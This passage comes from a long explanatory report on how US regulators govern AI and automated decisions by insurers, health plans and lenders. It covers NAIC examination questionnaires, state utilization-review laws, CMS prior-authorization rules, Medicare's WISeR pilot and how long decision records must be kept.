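- record retention, for which the bulletin sets no period

The list also includes assessments of "reproducibility" and "traceability". The bulletin defines neither term and sets no standard for meeting them, so it does not clearly require an insurer to be able to regenerate every past output. An insurer that had never considered whether it could do so would still be poorly prepared for an examiner's questions.

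An insurer should check a vendor before buying a system from it. Where "appropriate and available", the contract should give the insurer the right to audit the vendor or receive audit reports, and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators. The state may ask for the contract, records of the checks and the test results.

The bulletin gives consumers much less. Insurers should have procedures for telling people that AI is in use and for giving them an "appropriate" level of information, but the bulletin creates no new duty to state reasons. Its main term, "adverse consumer outcome", is also narrower than adverse action. It covers only decisions that harm a consumer and violate an insurance standard, which excludes lawful refusals.

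About 24 states had adopted the bulletin as of 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus*, a law firm's note for health insurers. Because the bulletin is guidance and lets insurers show compliance in other ways, its practical force comes from the examinations that states can already conduct under their statutes.

### The new examination questionnaire

NAIC's working group on AI drafted a common set of questions for examiners to use on those visits. It first called the draft the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and now calls it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Twelve states, including California, Colorado, Florida and Pennsylvania, began piloting it in March 2026, according to NAIC meeting papers (2026). Some used it within examinations they had already planned, and others sent it as a separate questionnaire.

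The supplement's first questions cover how many AI systems and models a company uses in each area, including underwriting, claims and fraud. The examiner can stop there if the use is limited, or go on to ask about governance, high-risk models and data. Draft 5.0, published for comment in September, includes requests for a full model inventory and an account of how the company makes its models explainable when they recommend or make decisions. NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a summary of the changes, lists the explainability question as new. The draft also covers whether a human takes part in decisions that affect consumers, how the company finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system.

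PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reports that examiners are also looking at systems' change histories and at whether a company can audit and explain an AI-generated outcome. Without a change history, an insurer can't tell which version of a model priced an earlier policy.

Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told the working group in August that he wanted to see, as evidence, an example of a person who challenged an AI result and changed it, and logs from which a company could reconstruct what an AI agent had done. Insurers most often tell him that a human is in the loop, but they mostly say so in conversation, and he had not seen much documentation. AM Best doesn't collect such information systematically, so this is one informed observer's impression, but it suggests that a written questionnaire would expose a gap between what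 insurers say and what they document.

The working group planned another draft in October and a vote on a final version at NAIC's November meeting. The exhibits are optional for states, and the September draft states that it is not intended to create new requirements for insurers' AI programmes.

### New York's letter and Colorado's statute

New York addresses reasons more directly in Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, which its Department of Financial Services issued in July 2024. The letter concerns insurers' use of AI and external consumer data, meaning outside information about a person that supplements traditional underwriting. Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance* that it applies only to underwriting and pricing, while the NAIC's bulletin also applies to claims. The homeowner's fraud score would therefore fall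 outside the letter if it were used in New York.

When a New York insurer refuses coverage, limits it or charges more for it, the department expects the insurer to explain what information it relied on and where that information came from. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, the insurer should also disclose whether it uses AI and data from outside vendors, and tell people that they can ask which specific data led to the result. Some life insurers use external data to approve policies quickly, without a medical examination. According to Mayer Brown (2024), if an applicant doesn't qualify for this automated underwriting, the insurer has 15 days to tell her why. She may still get a policy through the slower process.

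Plain-English reasons for a refusal may be difficult to give when two or more factors count only in combination, according to a commentary on JD Supra. Neither the letter nor the commentary to Regulation B provides a method for this. A New York insurer can reduce the problem by naming each factor, since the department wants all the information behind the decision and doesn't limit the list to four.

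The letter is guidance and doesn't amend existing law, according to Alston & Bird's *NYDFS Issues Final Circular Letter Guidance on Use of AI in Insurance* (2024). Its requirements to give reasons rest on New York's insurance statutes and regulations, so if the letter were withdrawn, those requirements would still apply to the extent that existing law already supports them.

Colorado's SB 21-169, passed in 2021, forbids insurers to use external consumer data, or algorithms and models that rely on it, in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, sex, disability or several other characteristics. The law is mainly about whether a decision is justified, so giving accurate reasons does not protect an insurer if its model unfairly discriminates against a racial group.

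Colorado's insurance division first issued detailed governance rules under the statute for life insurers, in November 2023. Since October 2025 the rules have also covered private car insurance and health benefit plans, and the first full compliance reports from car and health insurers are due in July 2026. Home insurers are subject to the statute but not to these rules. Covered insurers must keep an inventory of their external data and models, with version control and the reasons for changes. They must also have a process for answering consumers' questions that gives consumers enough information to take meaningful action after an adverse decision. This comes close to a duty to explain, but the rules set no list of reasons and no deadline. SB 26-189, Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions in general, is a separate statute.

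### Trade secrets and vendors' models

Insurers have objected more to the examination questionnaire than to the bulletin. In comments published by NAIC, the American Council of Life Insurers asked regulators to avoid unnecessary complexity, protect confidentiality, and develop the questionnaire more thoroughly before testing it. Several trade groups then asked for a voluntary pilot in a joint letter (Hilton, 2025, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*). Regulators let each state decide whether participation would be voluntary. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026) advised insurers that it could be mandatory in some states.

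Regulators answered questions about confidentiality by saying that states would use their examination authority, according to minutes from NAIC (2026). State examination laws generally keep what an insurer hands over out of public view, so this is a good answer for formal examinations but a weaker one when a state sends the questions outside an examination. Draft 5.0 directs examiners to cite the applicable confidentiality statutes, but it offers only the protection that the requesting state's law provides. An insurer that sends the same model inventory to several states therefore has to check the protections in each.

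Trade secrecy is no better a reason for withholding an explanation from an insurance customer than from someone denied credit. New York's letter bars insurers from citing the proprietary nature of their own or a vendor's algorithm to avoid giving specific reasons. The CJEU also refused to let companies decide for themselves whether trade secrecy justifies withholding an explanation.

Insurers have a stronger point about vendors. The law holds an insurer responsible for a decision even if it bought the model, but a small insurer may not have the bargaining power to get audit rights. NAIC concedes this with the phrase "appropriate and available." Imsirovic told regulators that the right to test a vendor's system, and notice of important updates, can be much harder to obtain than other controls. A vendor's update can also change how a system behaves without the insurer's involvement. The insurer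 may then explain refusals with reasons it checked against an earlier version of the model.

Relieving the insurer of responsibility would leave the customer with nobody to ask, since she has no contract with the vendor. Regulators are instead considering rules for the vendors themselves. NAIC's *Exposure Document Index* lists a draft framework for vendors of data and models, which a working group published on 16 November 2026 with comments due by 30 December. The draft covers only pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance, so if a vendor built the fraud model that flagged the homeowner's claim, regulators would still have to go through his insurer to find out how it works. California's insurance department is surveying insurers about their AI and will hold a workshop on 15 December that covers their responsibility for vendors' technology, according to Insurance Journal's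 *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

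## What a health plan must say and do when it refuses a treatment

The patient in the earlier example wanted an MRI of her lower back, and her plan's physician refused it because she had done four weeks of physiotherapy instead of the required six. Like an insurer that rejects a claim for water damage, the plan must give her a reason based on its terms and the facts of her case. It may also have to show that someone with clinical training considered her individually. How strict these duties are depends on who pays for her coverage.

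### If she is in a Medicare Advantage plan

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, set the basic rule for Medicare Advantage plans in an April 2023 regulation that has applied to coverage since January 2024. When a plan decides whether care is medically necessary, it must consider the patient's medical history, physician's recommendations and clinical notes. If the plan expects to refuse, a physician or another health professional with suitable expertise must review the case before the plan issues the denial.

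The regulation also limits the criteria a plan can use. The plan must follow traditional Medicare's coverage rules, and may write its own criteria only where those rules leave a question open. Those criteria must rest on widely used treatment guidelines or published research, and the plan must make them public. The plan therefore needs a published basis for the six weeks in the MRI case. Without one, it can't justify the denial, even if the physician read her chart carefully and applied the criterion correctly.

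In February 2024, CMS told plans that they may use software to help make coverage decisions but remain responsible for making sure those decisions follow the regulation. A plan breaks the rule if it relies on an algorithm that decides from a larger dataset instead of the patient's own history and notes. For example, a plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need nursing care after leaving hospital, but it can't end coverage based on the prediction alone. Patients accuse UnitedHealth of doing this in a pending lawsuit. CMS added that a plan can't let AI change published criteria over time. If retraining a model changes which scans a plan refuses, the plan may be applying a criterion it never published.

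Software that checks the patient's record against a public six-week criterion fits within these limits. A plan might instead use a model trained on 200,000 earlier requests, which estimates a 6% chance that her scan will change her treatment, and refuse any request below 10%. The plan hasn't published the 10% cut-off, and that is enough to make the refusal invalid. It is less clear whether the refusal also ignores her circumstances. The model relies on data from other patients, but so do clinical guidelines, and it did use her chart. If it left out her doctor's recommendation, though, the plan would have to consider the recommendation separately.

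In 2024, CMS proposed further rules on bias and discrimination in plans' use of AI, but the Trump administration did not finalize them, according to KFF. The trade organisation RISE, in *AI health insurance laws* (2026), reports that CMS left the subject to future rulemaking. The existing rule protects each patient's right to an individual decision but doesn't require a plan to check whether its software refuses treatment to some groups more often than to others.

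### Shorter deadlines and a specific reason

Another CMS regulation, CMS-0057-F, governs how plans answer prior authorization requests. CMS issued it in January 2024, and its first requirements took effect in January 2026. It covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program, including the private plans that states hire to run the last two. It also covers insurers that sell policies on the federally run Affordable Care Act marketplace, but not employer plans.

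A Medicare Advantage plan now has seven calendar days to answer an ordinary request, down from 14, and 72 hours to answer an urgent one. The same deadlines apply to Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program. Marketplace insurers don't have to meet the new deadlines, but they must still give reasons when they refuse a request.

Under that duty, the plan must give the requesting doctor a specific reason for a denial, whether by portal, fax or telephone. The reason is meant to help the doctor resubmit the request or appeal. "Not medically necessary" wouldn't help much because it doesn't show what is missing or when to try again, as "Records show four weeks of physiotherapy; criterion requires six" does. Separate Medicare Advantage rules require the plan to send the patient a notice with the specific reasons and instructions for appealing.

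Plans must also publish figures on their websites each year, and the first set was due by 31 March 2026. These include the percentages of requests they approved, denied, and approved after an appeal, and the average and median time to a decision. Because a plan may combine the figures for all services, routine approvals could hide a high refusal rate for MRI scans. The figures also don't show whether a plan used software in its decisions.

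From January 2027 the plans must run a data interface that connects with doctors' record systems. A doctor can use it to check whether a scan needs authorization and which documents the plan requires, then send the request and receive the answer. The patient's doctor might therefore learn about the six-week criterion before requesting the scan. Denials sent this way must still include a specific reason, so a generic code alone will not be enough.

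CMS-0057-F does not cover drugs. In 2026 CMS proposed extending prior authorization requirements to them, but the proposal is not binding unless CMS finalizes it.

### If her employer's plan refuses the scan

ERISA requires an employer plan to give written reasons and a fair review. The Labor Department's claims regulation fills in the details. The plan has 15 days to decide an ordinary request made before treatment, or 72 hours if it is urgent. A denial notice must be understandable to the patient and include:

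- the specific reasons
- the plan provisions behind the denial
- any further information she could supply to complete her claim, and why the plan needs it
- how to appeal, the time limits, and her right to sue
- any internal rule, guideline or protocol the plan relied on, or a statement that it relied on one and will send her a free copy if she asks
- for a denial on medical necessity, the clinical judgment that applies the plan's terms to her medical circumstances, or an offer to explain it free of charge

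The core of a good notice might read:

> We have denied the request for an MRI of your lower back. Under section 6.2, your plan covers only medically necessary services. Under our imaging guideline, we cover this scan after six weeks of physiotherapy, or sooner if there are warning signs such as numbness in the legs. Your records show four weeks of physiotherapy and no warning signs. Our physician concluded that waiting two more weeks is safe in your case. If you still have pain after completing the six weeks of physiotherapy, your doctor can send us the therapist's notes.

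A plan could meet the last two items on the list by saying only that it relied on an internal guideline and made a clinical judgment, and offering to send the guideline and an explanation of the judgment. A patient who doesn't ask for them would learn little from the notice, although the plan would still have to give her a specific reason.

The law firm Hodgson Russ describes a Labor Department complaint against a claims administrator that denied emergency room claims. According to the complaint, the denial notices omitted the standard for emergency coverage, the plan provisions behind the denial and the right to sue. They also didn't explain that the administrator had refused the claims because it lacked information showing an emergency, which patients would have needed to know to fix the problem.

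The claims regulation requires a plan to consult a health professional when a patient appeals a decision based on medical judgment, but it doesn't expressly require a clinician to make the first decision. KFF notes that many insurers pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review clinical denials of prior authorization, but the pledge is voluntary. ERISA's notice rule still gives plans some reason to exercise clinical judgment in the first decision, because a plan can't explain its clinical judgment about a patient if nobody exercised any.

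### Whether a model is an internal rule

The regulation refers to an "internal rule, guideline, protocol, or other similar criterion", wording the Labor Department wrote in 2000. KFF reports that the department has not yet explained what ERISA's "full and fair" review means for AI tools.

The disclosure requirement plainly covers the six-week guideline, even when the guideline is built into software. Whether it covers the model used to refuse scans with less than a 10% chance of changing treatment is less clear. A patient can make a strong case that the plan must disclose the 10% cut-off, because the plan chose it in advance and applies it to everyone. The plan could argue that a criterion is something people write down and apply, while the model only estimates a fact, much as a laboratory test does, but that argument works only for the 6% estimate itself.

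But the 10% cut-off is of little use to her unless she also knows how the plan arrived at 6%. The most natural reading is therefore that the criterion includes what the model measures, so the plan should disclose at least the outcome the model predicts, the information it uses and the cut-off. The Labor Department has said in its published answers on the regulation that a plan must disclose a rule it relied on but not the data used to develop it. By analogy, the patient could not demand the 200,000 earlier requests. It is unsettled whether she could demand the model's weights, which few patients could use.

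If a model only sorts requests, and the physician who receives her file never sees the score and reaches his own conclusion, the plan didn't rely on the model to deny the scan. Similarly, the insurer could deny the homeowner's claim without mentioning the fraud score. But if the physician sees "denial recommended" and agrees within seconds, the plan will find it much harder to say that it relied only on him.

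### The Labor Department's case over automatic denials

The Labor Department sued UMR, the claims administrator in the bulk-denial case mentioned earlier, in 2023. UMR is a UnitedHealth subsidiary, and Georgetown Law describes it as the nation's largest administrator of employer health plans. It served at least 2,136 plans covered by ERISA, according to the employee-benefits trade publication PLANSPONSOR.

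The Department of Labor alleged that UMR decided emergency room claims solely from diagnosis codes. Under federal law, the test is whether a "prudent layperson" would have thought the symptoms were an emergency. If someone with crushing chest pain turns out to have heartburn, a process based only on the final diagnosis will refuse to pay for a visit that was reasonable when the patient made it. The process lacked the facts that the legal standard depends on, so more precise coding wouldn't solve this.

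The other allegation was that UMR denied every claim for urine drug tests from August 2015 to August 2018 without determining whether the test was medically necessary, according to the complaint as summarised in *UnitedHealth to pay $20M to settle emergency claims lawsuit from Labor Department*, from Becker's. In 2019 it allegedly switched the code on these denials from lack of medical necessity to a request for more records. Changing the code can make a denial look like a request for records, but the plan still hasn't determined whether the patient's test was medically necessary.

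UMR settled in February 2025 without admitting or denying wrongdoing. The *Consent Order and Judgment* (2025) in the federal court for the Western District of Wisconsin requires payments totaling at least $20.25 million. Patients get $68.85 for each covered urine test, or up to $172.12 if they can prove they paid more. UMR must reprocess each emergency claim from its current clients' plans, pay what the plan's terms require and send the patient a revised explanation. It charges the payments to the employers' plans, which fund the benefits, but pays the administrative costs itself.

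UMR also told the court that it no longer used either policy, and it must give the Labor Department 60 days' notice before bringing one back. KFF notes that the allegations did not necessarily involve AI. No court ruled on them, so the case shows what the Labor Department is prepared to pursue but sets no precedent.

### What state laws require

Most state laws on AI in utilization review, the process of judging whether care is medically necessary, first specify who may issue a denial. They differ in how much software may contribute to that decision.

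| State | Who decides on medical necessity | Further duties | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | A licensed physician or other competent health professional | AI must use the patient's own history; regulators can inspect it | In force |
| Texas | An automated system may not make a denial, even partly | The insurance commissioner can audit the system at any time | In force |
| Arizona | The insurer's medical director, using independent judgment | None specific to AI | In force |
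| Illinois | A clinical peer; an algorithm can't be the sole decision-maker | Human review when a payer reduces a billing code, from 2028 | Mostly in force |
| Utah | A person using independent medical judgment | Disclosure of AI use to the state, doctors and patients | From January 2027 |

Texas has the strictest wording. Its law, as quoted by the American Medical Association, bans using an automated system to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". Insurers can still use such systems for administrative support and fraud detection. In the MRI case, an insurer could say that its software only counted the weeks of physiotherapy, which is support, and that a physician made the decision. If the software had instead labelled the request "recommend denial", a regulator could fairly ask whether it had partly made the decision. The safer design in Texas is the one Medicaid plans described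 to MACPAC, in which software either approves a request or refers it to a person.

In states that forbid only *sole* reliance on AI, an insurer can still let software recommend a denial, and any dispute is then about what the human reviewer did. Utah tries to address this by requiring independent medical judgment and forbidding reviewers to rely solely on recommendations "from any other source", according to *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) in the National Law Review. Washington State more concretely requires reviewers to look at the doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. A regulator can more easily check whether a reviewer opened the relevant records than whether the reviewer's judgment was independent.

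The requirement to use individual history closely follows the Medicare Advantage rule. California and Alabama have versions of it, and Washington adds that the AI's criteria can't be based solely on group data. This stops an insurer from refusing the MRI on the grounds that most patients with back pain recover without one, but the insurer can still apply the six-week criterion to the patient's own record.

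When Utah's disclosure law takes effect, insurers will have to describe on their websites, in plain language, their prior authorization requirements and their use of AI. A patient could then find out that her insurer uses AI, but not what the AI did with her request. Iowa's law, in force since July, is more useful to someone who has already been denied, because it requires the insurer to give written reasons and name the criteria it relied on, whether or not AI was involved.

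Other disclosures go to the regulator. Maryland insurers must report each quarter how many adverse decisions they made and whether they used AI or other software in making them (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026, *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*). The commissioner can investigate a large increase in adverse decisions. Washington insurers must report the share of denials that AI aided. These reports could eventually allow a comparison of denial rates with and without automation, which nobody had made when MACPAC looked. Their usefulness will depend on how insurers interpret "aided", which could mean anything from sorting the file to drafting the denial.

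California regulators can inspect a health plan's automated tool, and the Texas commissioner can do so at any time. An inspector can run many cases through the tool and notice, for example, that it always flags one diagnosis, which a patient could not discover from her own denial letter.

### How many states have such laws

KFF counted nine states with laws on AI in prior authorization or claims review as of 28 April 2026. *Federal vs. state AI rules* from Becker's lists them as Alabama, California, Illinois, Indiana, Maryland, Nebraska, Texas, Utah and Washington. Indiana's 2026 law restricts insurers' use of AI only in downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. It also bars doctors from using AI to submit claims that no person has reviewed.

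The number has since grown to at least 13. Georgia's governor signed a law on 5 May, and RISE adds Colorado and Iowa. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) lists a Minnesota law that took effect in August, although some other lists omit it. According to the Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA Priority AI Utilization Review Language Heads to Conference Committee* (2026), the Minnesota clause was still before a conference committee in mid-May, so lists from the spring would not have included it.

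Including Arizona would bring the count to 14. Public Citizen's *State Legislation Regulating Use of AI in Healthcare Coverage Decisions* lists the state's 2025 law as enacted. The law regulates the medical director's review without mentioning AI, which may be why KFF left it out. Connecticut is more doubtful because RISE includes it, but Public Citizen recorded four Connecticut bills on the subject as failing in 2025. The state announced AI rules for its own employees' health plans in September (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*).

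### Why most employer plans escape state law

Whether these laws protect the patient depends on how her employer pays for care. ERISA overrides state laws that relate to employee benefit plans, except those that regulate insurance. If her employer buys a policy from an insurer, the state can regulate the insurer, and the laws protect her. If her employer pays the claims from its own money, ERISA forbids the state to treat the plan as an insurer, so the exception doesn't apply.

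A patient may not know whether her employer or an insurer funds her plan. Employers that fund their own plans often hire a large insurer to process claims, so the same company's name appears on her card either way.

KFF expects ERISA to override state AI laws that relate to claims review in self-funded plans, although states and employers are still litigating how far it overrides state laws on pharmacy benefits. Illinois exempts self-funded ERISA plans from its downcoding law, which avoids the conflict. ERISA doesn't cover government plans, so Connecticut and Washington can set rules for their public employees' plans. Federal law also displaces most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans.

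The Trump administration has asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws while keeping general consumer protection law, and KFF warns that this could nullify state rules on prior authorization. A federal override would change little for patients in self-funded plans, who already depend on ERISA's notice rule, the insurers' pledge and the Labor Department's willingness to sue.

### Medicare's own experiment with AI review

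Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, used to require prior authorization for very few services. In January 2026 CMS began testing it more widely in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, through a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. The pilot covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, according to *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026). A doctor can still treat a patient without asking in advance, but a reviewer then checks the claim before Medicare pays it.

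CMS hired six technology companies to review the requests and invited them to use AI. Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the companies earn a percentage of the savings. The contractors that normally process Medicare claims are instead reimbursed for the cost of their reviews. GAO found that CMS calculates the companies' pay from requests that didn't lead to a paid claim. A human clinician must review every denial. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, and poor quality scores reduce its pay.

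These safeguards weaken the incentive to refuse care but don't remove it. The company returns its fee when somebody successfully challenges a wrong denial, but it still earns money from one that nobody challenges. Requiring clinical review doesn't remove the incentive either, because the reviewer works for the company.

CMS defends the pilot as a way to cut spending on services that may be fraudulent, wasteful or of little value. It cites an estimate that waste accounts for about 25% of US health care spending, and notes that Medicare Advantage plans already use AI to speed up reviews. This supports testing the technology, but not necessarily paying reviewers a share of the savings.

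The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS in March for records of the pilot and obtained about 1,000 pages. The group's own account, by Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, describes widespread delays and denials and reports of harm to patients. A further batch, released in October, contains letters in which CMS itself complained to four of the six companies. Hanson reports these findings:

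- In February, 459 cases in New Jersey were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. The company, Genzeon, was supposed to decide within three.
- In Arizona, Zyter had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients.
- In Washington, doctors complained of blank or incomplete letters from Virtix Health, and CMS questioned its "denial patterns".
- In Ohio, Innovaccer's online portal was still not working by a deadline that CMS had already extended by a month.

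Hanson's account gives no overall denial rate, so the letters are better evidence of delays and missing explanations than of wrong decisions. Genzeon took responsibility and reported that it had resolved most causes of its backlog. Zyter replied that its problems were technical and "did not affect the clinical review process". Even if that is true, a patient who receives no letter can't tell whether a sound review took place and has no stated reason to answer in an appeal.

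Some evidence shows how the delays affected patients. In April, 16 hospitals in Washington told their state association that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures that used to take about two weeks. Tahir describes an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drove ten hours in total for an injection that had previously required one trip. Neither account compares states in the pilot with similar states outside it, and all the CMS letters date from the pilot's first three months.

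GAO also concluded in May that CMS should have sent the document launching the pilot to Congress before it took effect, because the document transferred authority over some payment decisions to the companies. In July, Senate Republicans defeated an attempt to end the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A House committee had voted in June to cut off the pilot's funding, but Congress left that provision out of the temporary spending law that expires on 11 December. Unless Congress or CMS stops it, WISeR will run until the end of 2031, and CMS may add more states and services.

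## The records that must be kept, and for how long

To check the stated reason for a partly automated decision months later, a patient, examiner or judge would need the company to have stored the model version, the input values as of the decision date, the score, a record of what the human reviewer did, and the letter. None of the main retention rules mentions model versions. Most of the rules were written when files were kept on paper, so lawyers have to argue from general wording about which other records they cover.

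| Rule | Who keeps the records | Minimum period | Who may see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B, consumer credit | Lender | 25 months after notifying the applicant | Enforcement agencies; the applicant only through a lawsuit |
| Regulation B, business credit | Lender | 12 months; for larger businesses 60 days, or 12 months if the applicant asks in time | The same |
| State insurance rules, claims | Insurer | The year the claim closes plus 3 years (Missouri), 4 (Rhode Island) or 5 (New Hampshire) | State examiners |
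| State insurance rules, policies | Insurer | The policy term plus 2 years (Missouri) or 4 (Rhode Island) | State examiners |
| State insurance rules, refused applications | Insurer | 3 years (Missouri); the current year plus 4 (Rhode Island) | State examiners |
| Medicare Advantage | Health plan | 10 years | The federal health department, GAO and those they appoint |
| ERISA claims rule | Health plan | None stated | The patient, free of charge |
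| AI Act, logs of high-risk systems | Provider and deployer, for the logs each controls | 6 months | Public authorities |

### What a lender has to keep

CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires the borrower's lender to keep her application, the refusal notice, the statement of reasons and any written complaint from her alleging a violation. The lender must also keep "any other written or recorded information used in evaluating the application". That covers the credit report its software fetched and, if the software recorded it, her score of 615. It also covers any notes an underwriter made, but the rule doesn't require the underwriter to make any.

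It is less clear whether the lender must keep the scorecard. The scorecard fits the rule's wording because it is a written table of points that the lender used to evaluate her. But the rule exempts material that the lender returned to the applicant at her request, which suggests that it was meant to cover papers about the applicant, such as pay slips. Elsewhere, the rule explicitly requires a lender that sends out prescreened credit offers to keep the list of criteria it used to choose the recipients.

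The rule is broader for existing accounts. When a lender cuts a customer's card limit, it must keep any recorded information "concerning the adverse action", whether or not it used the information to decide.

The CFPB's commentary on the rule makes two allowances for computerized records. If software decides using only items entered from a written application, a lender may keep only those items and discard the rest of the form. A lender also doesn't need a paper copy of a notice if it can "regenerate all pertinent information in a timely manner". Neither allowance lets the borrower's lender discard her credit report, because its software used more than her application.

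### A five-year right to sue on a 25-month file

If the lender sent the borrower her refusal on 10 March 2026, it may discard her file on 10 April 2028. But she can sue over a violation for five years under the CFPB's *§ 1002.16 Enforcement, penalties and liabilities*, so if the notice itself broke the law, she has until 10 March 2031. The lender may have no file for the last 35 months before that deadline. The three-year period in Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions would also end before it.

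Applicants once had two years to sue, so the 25-month retention period outlasted the deadline by a month. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, raised the deadline to five years, as CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) records, but the retention period stayed at 25 months.

A borrower usually has five years to sue, even if she learns of the violation late. The statute counts from the "date of the occurrence of the violation", and in 2008 the Fifth Circuit cited a Supreme Court remark that this wording would rule out counting from the date of discovery. The one extension applies if an agency or the Attorney General starts a case within the five years, which gives the borrower one year from that date to bring her own. For example, if the government filed in February 2031, she would have until February 2032.

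The gap can hurt either side. If she claims in the fourth year that "length of credit history" wasn't a true reason, she will normally have to prove it, and the scorecard that could prove it may be gone. If the reason was true, the lender has lost the evidence that would have ended the case quickly. The lender faces actual damages and, unless it is a public body, punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual case. In a class action, punitive damages are capped at $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. To have its evidence for as long as it can be sued, a lender would need to keep it for about six years.

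The CFPB excuses a lender that loses a file within the 25 months through an inadvertent error, such as a computer malfunction, if the lender corrects the problem going forward. It doesn't excuse errors of legal judgment, such as deleting consumer files after 12 months because someone misread the rule.

### Litigation holds and lost evidence

Regulation B requires a lender to keep the relevant records past the usual retention period if it knows that it is under investigation or facing an enforcement proceeding for a suspected violation, or if a plaintiff has served it with a lawsuit. It must then keep them until the matter ends. A complaint letter doesn't extend the period. If a borrower writes in month 24 alleging discrimination, the regulation still lets the lender discard her file a month later.

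Federal courts also require a company to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. A letter from the borrower's lawyer would often be enough to trigger this duty. The company usually meets it through a *litigation hold*, an instruction to suspend routine deletion. For an automated decision, besides preserving emails and documents, the company has to stop the software from purging its logs, save the current model before retraining overwrites it, and tell the vendor to do the same.

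Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence it should have kept, and the lost evidence can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to cure the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the deletion. If the judge finds that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable, or may decide the case against that party. Carelessness, however serious, doesn't justify these heavier penalties.

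A lender that deleted the borrower's file in month 26 on its normal schedule, with no dispute in sight, faces little risk under Rule 37(e). A lender that overwrote the scorecard a week after the borrower's lawyer wrote would have to explain why. Breaking a separate retention rule doesn't settle whether Rule 37(e) applies. The committee that drafted the current version noted that a company can have a regulatory duty to keep a record without having had a duty to keep it for that lawsuit.

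### What bank supervisors expect about models

A duty to record the model itself would most naturally appear in the guidance on model risk. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced the main guidance, SR 11-7, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Many descriptions of banks' duties still cite SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter of April 2011. One of the other two regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced the change to its banks in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

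The 2011 letter called for documentation detailed enough that "parties unfamiliar with a model can understand how the model operates", as quoted in CIMCON's *What is SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management?*, a software vendor's guide. The new text on documentation is two sentences long. It describes adequate documentation as helpful for continuing operations, tracking recommendations and exceptions, and fixing faulty models. It also calls a model inventory common industry practice and says an effective one should contain enough information to understand the risks.

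The guidance sets no retention period and no enforceable standards. The Federal Reserve states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators may still act on violations of law and on unsafe practices caused by poor model risk management. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so a bank that uses a language model to summarise loan files must work out its own controls. It also excludes rule-based software not based on statistical, economic or financial theory, which could include a scorecard with hand-picked points. It may not cover online lenders that aren't banks.

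Even a bank that follows the guidance closely will have documented its models but not its individual decisions. It might have a thorough account of version 14 of its scorecard and a file showing that an applicant scored 615, but no record that version 14 produced that score. Storing the version number with each score would fix this at almost no cost. Purchased models are harder to document because, as the guidance acknowledges, a vendor may not hand over the code, data or method.

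### Claim files that allow reconstruction

Insurance regulators were already asking for something closer to a full decision record before most insurers used machine learning. Several states have similar rules on the records an insurer must keep for market conduct examinations, in which state officials check how it treats customers. The Rhode Island Department of Business Regulation's version requires a claim file to be clear and specific enough that "pertinent events and dates of these events can be reconstructed". *Insurer Record Retention*, in the Missouri Code of State Regulations, uses the same words, as does the New Hampshire statute reproduced by Counsel Stack.

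If the homeowner with the burst pipe lived in Rhode Island, his file would have to include the adjuster's log, the investigation documents, the inspection report and any recorded telephone calls about the claim. The rule doesn't mention fraud scores, and the insurer may omit the score of 0.74 from the denial letter, but it would struggle to defend leaving the score out of the file. The referral that sent an investigator to his house is surely a pertinent event, and nobody could reconstruct the reason for it without the score.

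The rules on policy files are the best argument that an insurer must keep old model versions. Missouri requires the file to include any manuals, guidelines or similar material an examiner would need for "the reconstruction of the rating and underwriting of the policy". Rhode Island and the West Virginia Code of State Rules add examples, including rating manuals, underwriting rules, credit reports or scores, and underwriters' notes. A pricing model serves the same purpose as a rating manual, so an examiner could reasonably ask for the version that set a particular price. The insurer needs only one copy of each version, because one copy of a manual can serve every file it applies to.

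In Missouri, examiners must also be able to see the records that staff used to enter information into a computer-based rating or underwriting record. Insurance Journal (2002) reported that members of the National Association of Independent Insurers, a trade group, were worried about a similar requirement in a proposed revision of the model regulation, and about date-stamping documents in claim files. Rhode Island's rule includes the date stamps but not the sentence about computer inputs.

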